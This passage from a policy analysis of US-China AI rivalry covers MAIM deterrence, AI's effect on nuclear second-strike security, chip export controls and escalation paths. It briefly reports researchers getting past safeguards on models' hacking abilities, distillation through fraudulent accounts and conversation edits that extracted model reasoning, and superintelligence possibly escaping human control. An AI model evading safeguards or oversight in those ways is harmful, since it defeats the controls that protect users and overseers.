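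Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. There would be about two such cases for every three in which MAIM works as its proponents expect. They wouldn't have to mean war, because the United States might carry on in better-protected data centers. One researcher's guesses can't establish the real odds, but they do show that MAIM can be a dangerous policy even if every step looks fairly plausible.

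Whether someone should support MAIM depends on what they fear most. People who think a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly escape human control may accept some risk of war to slow it down, but those who think an American lead would be safe have no reason to. Supporters of MAIM might also leave data centers somewhat exposed to sabotage, while supporters of an American lead would harden them as soon as possible.

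### Making an attack pointless

Mazarr objects to MAIM partly because he thinks it misunderstands the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction discouraged attacks because each side could retaliate after being hit, whereas MAIM would encourage each side to threaten attacks before it had been hit. Root's models of mutual sabotage suggest that the habit of making such threats might be hard to stop.

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium," in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would invest in intelligence about Chinese progress and in its own AI, so that it wouldn't be tempted to do something desperate because it had been surprised or had fallen far behind. It would also protect its data centers, power supplies and wider society well enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr admits that the promises would achieve little by themselves,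 because the two governments don't trust each other.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War and propose deterring AI-related conflict by making the industry resilient without disrupting American progress. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading computing across protected sites with spare capacity, so that no single strike could cripple a project.

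Resilience seems safer than an arrangement that depends on threats of sabotage, but it addresses only part of the commitment problem. Although it makes an attack less likely to succeed, it doesn't slow the shift in power or make a stronger country's promises more believable. A Chinese government that feared a permanent American advantage would still fear it, and might look for an easier target. Mazarr's case therefore depends heavily on his expectation that progress will be gradual. If he is wrong, hardened data centers would protect the American lead without removing China's reason to fight.

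## Would a lead in AI undo nuclear deterrence?

A lead in AI would probably not undo nuclear deterrence. Even a large American lead is unlikely to let Washington destroy all of China's nuclear weapons at once, or shoot down the ones that survive. But Chinese leaders might fear that it could, and some of the precautions they might take would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

### What protects a second strike

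A second strike is a country's nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack on it. It is secure if no attacker can count on preventing it. A country with a secure second strike is very hard to invade, even if it is otherwise weak. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but a few of North Korea's might survive an attack and destroy cities.

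Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because they can hide in a whole ocean. Trucks carrying missiles can leave their bases and keep moving. Silos cannot move, so they depend on thick concrete and on there being many of them. Spare warheads can be stored in tunnels. None of this helps unless the command links also survive an attack on the capital, so that an order to fire can reach the crews.

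Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give these estimates for January 2026:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | 3,700 | 620 |
| Of these, on missiles or at bomber bases | 1,770 | Perhaps 34 |
| Total, including retired warheads | 5,042 | 620 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 6 |
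| Long-range land-based missiles | 400, all in silos | In silos and on trucks, with more launchers than the United States has |

The American force is about as safe from attack as nuclear weapons can be. About 12 of its submarines normally carry missiles, up to 20 each, and a missile usually has four or five warheads. A single submarine that survived an attack could therefore have 80 to 100 warheads.

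China's nuclear force is less secure than America's. China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so a surprise attack might destroy them before crews could mount them. This practice seems to be changing. American officials have privately told Kristensen and Korda that a Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear weapons. Because China is less able to retaliate after a first strike, an American lead in AI threatens it more than a Chinese lead would threaten the United States.

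China is also building more warheads. The Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, up from the low 200s in 2020, and projected more than 1,000 by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 600 in July.

China would have to speed up again to reach the projected 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030. That would take about 76 new warheads a year, but by SIPRI's estimates China added only about 20 in 2025, down from an earlier pace of about 100 a year (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues, however, that the Pentagon has a record of underestimating China. On November 20, 2026, Trump said China would catch up with the United States within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building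 nuclear weapons 'hot and heavy'*. To do that, if the American stockpile stayed the same size, China would have to add about 300 warheads a year, three times its fastest recent pace.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

The argument that second strikes are becoming less secure is older than today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that countries had protected their weapons by hardening and hiding them, and that technology was making both less effective. They calculated that an American submarine-launched missile had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance by 2017, mostly because the missiles had become more accurate. Hiding missiles matters more if silos no longer protect them, but Lieber and Press thought better satellites, drones and other sensors were making missiles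 harder to hide as well.

The main remaining advantage of hiding nuclear weapons is that nobody can look at everything, and AI could reduce that advantage. A radar image of a truck, a burst of radio traffic and a warm patch of road may each mean little, but combining them, which is called sensor fusion, might reveal a missile launcher. An AI model could compare millions of images and signals much faster than human analysts.

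Mobile missile launchers are much easier to find when satellites photograph them more often. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometers half an hour after a photograph, an area of about 1,250 square kilometers. With a photograph every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometers. According to The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026), American intelligence believes China's low-orbit satellites can already photograph any spot on Earth within 30 minutes. The United States has no land-based mobile nuclear missiles for them to find, but this capability shows how good commercial and military satellites have become.

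**Submarines.** Radar and light barely penetrate seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. AI might pick out a submarine's faint engine noise from the sounds of waves, whales and cargo ships, or coordinate large numbers of underwater drones. China's recent move to longer-range missiles partly protects its submarines, which can threaten more targets while staying closer to home.

**Command networks.** An attacker might use AI to break into the systems that carry launch orders. The measured American lead is largest on the hardest cyber tasks, so Chinese planners have some reason to worry. But blocking those orders would leave the warheads intact. As Fearon points out, the target could repair its communications, so the attacker would also have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government.

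**Missile defense.** AI might improve missile defense by distinguishing real warheads from decoys and choosing targets for interceptors. In January 2025, Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. A shield that couldn't stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so it is most threatening when combined with one.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

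Suppose China has 100 warheads that can reach the United States, and an American attack has a 98 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, two would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent, so there is about an 87 percent chance that China could retaliate.

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented for illustration.

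| Situation | Average number of warheads that get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate targets, each destroyed with probability 0.98 | 2 | 13% |
| The same targets, but with probability 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 600 separate targets, with probability 0.98 | 12 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 separate targets at 0.98, then a defense that stops half the survivors | 1 | 37% |
| Ten submarines with ten warheads each, each submarine destroyed with probability 0.98 | 2 | 82% |
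| A single flaw that disables all 100 warheads with probability 0.98 | 2 | 98% |

The last two rows drop the assumption of independence. The average number of survivors is still two, but failures now come in groups, so the attacker is much more likely to destroy every warhead. When the attack does fail, many warheads can survive, and in the last row there is a 2 percent chance that all 100 do.

Command networks may be the most worrying target for AI because many weapons could depend on the same network or software, while missile trucks and submarines have to be found one by one. Shared faults can also arise without an enemy's involvement. The Pentagon reports that corruption in Chinese weapons buying led to missile silos with malfunctioning lids. A general who discovered that would probably wonder whether other equipment was faulty too.

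A single leaked warning or a bug in the attacker's own targeting software could also ruin the whole operation. A president would need to know how likely such failures were and how they were linked, but there is no past disarming strike from which to learn either.

### Why an attack would probably fail

Fearon's reply to the pessimists rests largely on this lack of experience. An AI system could learn to run a national air traffic network because the same situations recur every day. A disarming strike would happen only once, and nobody could rehearse its thousands of steps together against the real enemy. AI could run better simulations, but planners would have no good way to tell whether the simulations were right.

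The defender can also make the problem harder. It can add decoys, or choose a launcher's next hiding place by flipping a coin, so that no amount of intelligence can predict the location from past behavior. It can separate its command systems from outside networks and send orders using random codes that exist only on paper. If the oceans did become transparent, the great powers could put missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy ships can't reach them. Fearon mentions Lake Qinghai in China as an example.

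Missile defense has a similar weakness, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A country could hide them on the seabed or smuggle them into the enemy's cities. Fearon notes that drug smugglers succeed despite enormous efforts to stop them. Russia has already been working on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defense. It claimed to have tested the torpedo in October 2025.

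In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI will help the side hiding its nuclear forces at least as much as the side searching for them, because AI can also generate convincing false signals. According to Fearon, Geist also argues that combining sensor data well enough for a perfect first strike may be computationally impossible, even with quantum computers.

To see the difficulty, suppose 20 trucks, some of them decoys, each appear once in a set of photographs and once in a set of radar images. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the two sets. Computers can efficiently find the best match between two sets, but nobody knows a method that always works quickly for three or more, and a real search would involve many more sets.

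AI may still be able to find missiles, since problems with no perfect quick solution often have good approximate ones. Radar systems, for example, track many aircraft at once every day. Geist's argument matters because a disarming strike must be nearly perfect. As the table shows, even 98 percent falls far short against 100 separate targets.

Evidence from the 1991 Gulf War also supports Geist, though it is old. American and allied aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, in open desert and with control of the air, but a survey commissioned by the US Air Force couldn't confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors are far better now, but China is much larger than Iraq and can shoot back. On the other hand, the US Navy secretly followed many Soviet submarines during the Cold War, so a force can be much less hidden than its owner believes.

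Fearon's argument is convincing for a country that has prepared its forces well, but weaker for one that hasn't finished preparing. New launchers, decoys and communications take years to build, and AI could improve faster, so China could be temporarily vulnerable. Fearon accepts that AI could raise the chance of a successful first strike against unchanged forces. He also has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he doubts nuclear war would be the worst problem in that case.

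### What fear could do

Chinese leaders may take precautions even against a disarming strike that wouldn't work, especially if they think Washington believes it would. They could build more warheads, which is effective, judging by the row with 600 targets, and doesn't require anyone to make faster decisions. But Washington would probably respond. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 and never covered China, and Kristensen and Korda think the Trump administration may put more warheads on its missiles. Each side could then cite the other's additions to justify its own.

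China could also spread its warheads out and keep more of them on missiles in peacetime. A surprise attack would then be less likely to catch them in storage, but more officers would have custody of usable weapons, which would make accidents and unauthorized launches more likely.

The most dangerous option is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. China's missiles would leave before an attack could destroy them, but launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Ground radars would then confirm the alarm. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders might have about 20 minutes to decide, and less if it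 came from a nearby submarine.

The Pentagon believes China is already developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, and has loaded more than 100 missiles into silos to support it. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 it agreed with the United States that humans should control any decision to use them. Human control would help less if people had only a few minutes to decide and only a computer's assessment to rely on.

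Fearon's own remedies could be alarming too. He suggests that a country worried about interference with its missiles could program them before launch and cut off all later contact, though he admits this would be dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities would preserve deterrence, but if one were discovered, it could start the war it was meant to prevent.

Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its prospects, because few leaders would think the gain worth the risk. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can outbid the stronger one. If Washington thought AI had made it safer, it might bid higher over Taiwan, while Beijing still thought its deterrent was sound.

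A conventional war could bring on such a crisis without anyone intending it. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American forces might use AI to hunt DF-26 launchers because the missiles threaten ships and bases. Chinese commanders would see the Americans destroying part of their nuclear force and might not know whether the hunt would stop there. This scenario seems more plausible than a surprise attack in peacetime, and it doesn't require AI to find every launcher.

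### Has AI already changed either country's nuclear forces?

There is little public evidence that a lead in AI has undone nuclear deterrence. Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many of the systems that command nuclear forces. They assume it is used mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, training crews and routine monitoring, rather than for choosing targets or advising leaders in a crisis. They have to assume this because all nuclear powers keep such systems secret.

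China's nuclear build-up began too early for the current AI race to have caused it. Commercial satellite images revealed new silo fields in 2021, and the stockpile was already growing quickly before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since then, the AI race has intensified while warhead production has slowed. One would expect the opposite if fear of AI were driving production, although China may have had trouble making enough material. The Pentagon reports delays at two reactors that could produce weapons-grade plutonium.

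Causes older than the AI race are enough to explain most of China's nuclear modernization. Kristensen and Korda think nuclear powers modernize mainly to keep a secure second-strike capability as their rivals' offensive and defensive weapons improve. Accurate American missiles and missile defenses gave Beijing that reason well before AGI became a concern.

The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing jammers to use against radar satellites, which could be a response to AI-assisted tracking. Blocking radar images would help to hide mobile missiles, but it would also hide ordinary ships, aircraft and troops, which China would want in any war. A planner who fears older sensors would ask for much the same jammers, decoys and extra launchers as one who fears AI, so the equipment alone isn't enough to tell which fear prompted it.

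## Do chip controls and trade dependence restrain the rivalry or sharpen it?

The United States and China can also hurt each other by refusing to sell things the other needs. So far, fear of losing those supplies has made both governments more careful from month to month. But each now sees its dependence as a weakness to get rid of, so the restraint may not last.

### What each side can withhold

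The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Much of world business runs through networks with a few hubs, because companies benefit from using the same suppliers and payment systems as everyone else. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut an enemy off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, the European Union made SWIFT, the messaging service behind most international payments, disconnect Iranian banks. The government can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell.

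Making advanced chips depends on companies in several countries. American companies design most AI chips and sell the leading design software and many chipmaking machines. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the best chips. Washington's foreign direct product rule applies American law to chips made abroad with certain American software or tools. TSMC uses such tools, so it needs permission from Washington to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer.

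China's main hubs are in minerals. Rare earths are 17 metals used in the magnets of electric motors and missiles, among other things. They are fairly common in the ground but hard and dirty to separate. China does 91 percent of the refining and makes 94 percent of the magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Those shares match the International Energy Agency's figures for 2024. China's hold on other minerals varies. It produces 99 percent of the world's basic gallium but only 36 percent of mined antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

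Mineral bans work faster than chip bans. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it lacked rare-earth magnets. A Chinese AI company that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones, so it falls behind gradually. China's control of minerals is therefore better for forcing a quick deal, and US control of chips for slowing a rival over years. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker describes that as too optimistic and reports that China will probably dominate the supply until at least 2030.

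### Why expectations matter more than trade itself

People have long argued that trade prevents war because fighting would ruin the trade. Skeptics reply that dependence on an enemy gives a country a reason to seize what it needs. Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that either view can be right, depending on whether the dependent state expects trade to continue.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gains 10 a year from trade but would lose 10 a year if its suppliers cut it off, because it no longer makes those goods itself. If it thinks trade has an 80 percent chance of continuing, the relationship is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6. If it thinks the chance is only 30 percent, the value falls to −4. For a country twice as dependent, the gain and the loss both double, so the values are 12 and −8. Greater dependence therefore makes peace more attractive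 when leaders expect trade to last, and less attractive when they don't.

Japan in 1941 is the usual warning that cutting off trade can lead to war. It bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington froze Japanese assets that summer, and in December it went to war, partly to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. But the freeze was a response to Japanese conquests, so trade expectations don't explain the whole conflict. China is also much less exposed than Japan was. It can run its economy and armed forces without Nvidia's newest chips, whereas the Japanese navy would have stopped within about two years without oil.

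Under Copeland's theory, the effect of chip controls depends on what Beijing expects next. Beijing might find a fixed limit on chip sales annoying but tolerable, while a limit that tightens every year gives it reason to think that other goods could be restricted too.

### Move and countermove, 2022 to 2025

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | |
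| July 2023 | | Announces licensing for gallium and germanium exports |
| October 2023 | Covers weaker chips, more tools and more countries | Announces tighter licensing for graphite |
| December 2024 | Restricts the fast memory that AI chips need | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs steeply | Requires licenses for seven rare earths |
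| September 2025 | Extends its blacklists to subsidiaries | |
| October 2025 | Threatens a further 100 percent tariff, then agrees to a truce | Widens its rare earth controls, then agrees to a truce |

The United States expanded its chip controls partly because companies found ways around them. The 2022 rules limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections but nearly the same computing speed. In 2023 the Commerce Department replaced that test with one based on performance per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

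The stated purpose of the controls also grew. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, justified the early rules by citing the chips' military importance. By December 2024 the aim was to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). This change gave Chinese officials reason to doubt that the restrictions would stop at military uses.

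The worst escalation so far began on September 29, 2025, when the US automatically extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). Ten days later China copied the logic of the US foreign direct product rule, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff the next day. Each response was much larger than the move before it, as one would expect in a fragile relationship.

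Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule for a year, and China suspended its October rules and its ban on mineral exports to the United States. Dependence had restrained both governments, because neither could withstand the other's next step for long. But much of the deal only removed threats that were a few weeks old. The main chip controls and China's general system of mineral export licenses stayed in place.

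### Selling China older chips

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip from the generation before its newest, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. It required applicants to list remote users linked to China and several other countries, and an outside laboratory to test every shipment. Washington would have learned from the sales who was using the chips, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

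By late April, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that no H200s had shipped, according to Telegraph India's *White House accuses China of large-scale theft of US AI intellectual property*. Beijing also had doubts about such sales. In 2025, its regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying weaker Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, presumably to help Chinese suppliers.

Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Selling China older chips could keep it behind and dependent on US chips. It would also give Beijing some reason to expect trade to continue, though not on equal terms.

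### The dispute spreads to models

Chip controls can't stop a Chinese company from learning from an American model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect most of the evidence.

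In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, formally accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The same week, a House committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish such groups, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

On September 9, China's Commerce Ministry replied to a later American advisory, calling distillation a common and neutral technique and promising countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The charge of a double standard has some basis. American companies distill their own models, and the American maker of the coding tool Cursor admitted building a product on a Chinese open model. But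 using a model that its developer gives away is different from opening thousands of false accounts.

By mid-October, Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese AI company over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). American AI companies mostly relied on technical defenses. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation because such edits had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

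Washington has shown that it can withhold a model from the whole world. On June 12 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreigner, even an employee in the United States, use its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. By July 1 the Commerce Department had lifted the controls without explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

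This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The legal basis was weak because the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

The June order hit allies as hard as China, where Anthropic already restricted access. It may even have helped Chinese developers, because it gave customers outside the United States a reason to prefer open Chinese models. A foreign company that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever either government decides.

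### The November rule and Beijing's reply

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centers, which earlier rules had allowed (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The new rule took effect three days later.

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so each chip counts as roughly 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

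That is enough for an ordinary business but not for a leading AI developer. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model in 2024. The same training would take about five months on 750 similar chips, and frontier models now need far more computing.

Linked data centers count as one, so splitting the work among several sites doesn't avoid the rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The exporter must also find out who owns or controls the data center's customers. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licenses too, with an exception for certain American companies.

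The rule leaves some room for negotiation. Officials will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and data centers already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and it formally repeals an unenforced Biden-era rule that would have controlled the weights, or internal numbers, of some advanced models.

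China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" on November 17, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

A week later, the Commerce Ministry took a milder step by extending the suspension of its minerals ban to January 27, 2027, when it could have retaliated just by letting the suspension expire on November 27. The same day that it granted the extension, a subsidiary of a Chinese airline announced an order for 50 Boeing jets. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) found no evidence that these decisions were connected to the reinstatement of Nvidia's Jensen Huang on November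 23, which Trump had lobbied for. Still, Huang's return must have been welcome in Beijing.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told the newspaper that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided. The Commerce Department had issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, after weeks of infighting. If Beijing thinks the rule came from one faction, it can still expect trade to continue under Trump. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

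In June, after the Pentagon blacklisted some Chinese companies, China retaliated without ending the truce. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) reported that Beijing imposed export controls on ten American firms, including the rare earth producer MP Materials. China also restricted 46 firms from selling to its government, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026). Both of China's responses in 2026 were restrained compared with October 2025.

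The truce expires soon, on January 10, 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and the two governments are negotiating an extension. The suspension of the minerals ban ends on January 27, and the 90 days for existing data centers end on February 17. Washington added another strain on November 25 by announcing plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. People familiar with the plan told reporters that total tariffs would stay within the agreed levels, so the announcement may matter less than it sounds.

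### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls argue that they lengthen the American lead and give Washington time and something to bargain with. The evidence that they slow China is fairly strong. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times. If Washington closed both routes and China found no replacement, China would have about 40 percent less than forecast. Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times article *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* said the rule would not hold back Chinese AI, but their government's threat to retaliate suggests that the rule would do some harm.

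The claim that controls give Washington bargaining power is weaker. Washington did trade away its ownership rule in 2025, but mainly to remove Chinese measures that had followed it. A control also gives bargaining power only if the other side believes Washington would lift it in return for concessions. Officials who want the longest possible lead don't want to lift it for any concession, so the benefits of a longer lead and more bargaining power partly conflict.

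Opponents argue that chip controls lead Beijing to believe it will only get weaker by waiting, which is the usual motive for preventive attack. They also argue that the controls speed up China's own chip industry by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. China created a third state investment fund for chips in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But it created the first in 2014, long before the controls, so the controls probably accelerated the effort without causing it. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the Nvidia chips that are permitted also suggests that it wants a domestic chip industry with or without the controls.

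The opponents' arguments also conflict. If the controls help China build a strong chip industry, China gains by waiting and has less reason to attack, but waiting looks worse if that industry disappoints. The controls are therefore most dangerous when they work and Beijing expects them to keep working. Xi's patience in November suggests he doesn't yet think waiting will weaken his position, although a party congress in 2027 also gives him a reason to keep relations calm.

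### How many chips does China have?

China's output of AI chips is growing but is still small compared with Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, those chips would match fewer than 500,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a design from 2022. Huawei may not meet that target, and both Huawei and American officials have reasons to skew their figures.

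In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that Huawei had used shell companies to get the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to manufacture more than two million of the main processors for its AI chips. Counting every Huawei chip as made in China would therefore exaggerate how quickly Chinese factories have improved.

Smuggling is even harder to measure. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. More recently, US officials have focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company they suspect of smuggling. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted after a classified warning about the company in May 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026).

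In the Institute for Progress forecast, legal rental mattered more than four times as much as smuggling. The November rule therefore targets the larger source, but it may push some rental customers to smugglers or Huawei.

### Taiwan's factories

Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors in 2019, according to a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share has probably fallen. Beijing claims the island and has threatened to take it by force.

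Some argue that the chip factories protect Taiwan, because an invasion would wreck an industry that China's own electronics factories depend on and would give other countries a strong reason to defend the island. The journalist Craig Addison called the chip factories a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan strengthen this deterrent by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded.

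Export controls weaken the protection Taiwan gets from China's reliance on its chips. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, but the less it can buy of the best ones, the less it would lose by destroying the factories that make them. Copeland's theory would predict a higher risk of conflict here, since China depends on a supplier it no longer expects to have.

The opposite view is that the factories invite an attack. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese government-linked think tank, said China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the plants would not be operable after an invasion, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and spare parts.

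A more serious version of the argument is that a China trailing in AI might prefer that nobody had Taiwan's chip factories, since the American lead in compute depends on a steady supply from them. But the chips already in American data centers would keep working, and China would be starting a war with a nuclear power just to slow a rival's chip purchases. It would have to be desperate about AI to do that, and the evidence so far suggests it isn't.

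Politics probably matters much more than chips in the dispute over Taiwan. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, and TSMC was founded only in 1987. The crises of the 1950s had nothing to do with chips, and the 1995–96 crisis followed a visit by Taiwan's president to the United States. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit covered Taiwan but not the new chip rule. Xi asked Washington to avoid major disruptions over the island, and Trump said the United States did not support its independence, according to Global Times.

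Chips could still affect the timing of an attack if Beijing were already close to deciding on one for political reasons. They would also make any war over Taiwan a crisis for the AI industry within days.

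## How could an AI incident become a crisis between the two governments?

An AI incident is most likely to become a crisis if one government finds an intruder in an important network, wrongly concludes that the other sent it, and responds before anyone can establish the facts. The United States and China have hacked each other for decades without coming close to war over it, so most incidents will probably end in complaints or sanctions. An incident during a confrontation over Taiwan, or one that involved the systems that control nuclear weapons, would be much more dangerous.

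### From intrusion to response

The path from incident to crisis has four steps:

1. Technicians find an intruder in a network that matters, such as a power grid or a ministry.
2. They can't tell who sent it or what it is for.
3. Officials who have to advise a leader within hours assume the worst, because that seems like the safer mistake.
4. The government retaliates or moves its forces. If the other government had nothing to do with the intrusion, it sees an unprovoked attack and may respond in turn.

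Officials can reasonably treat an intrusion as the start of an attack even when it probably isn't. Let p be the chance that it is, L the harm from waiting if an attack has begun, and W the harm from responding if one hasn't. Responding makes sense when p is greater than W/(W + L). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, officials should respond only when an attack is more likely than not. If waiting is nine times as harmful, a 10 percent chance is enough to justify a response, even though officials who respond at those odds will be wrong nine times out of ten.

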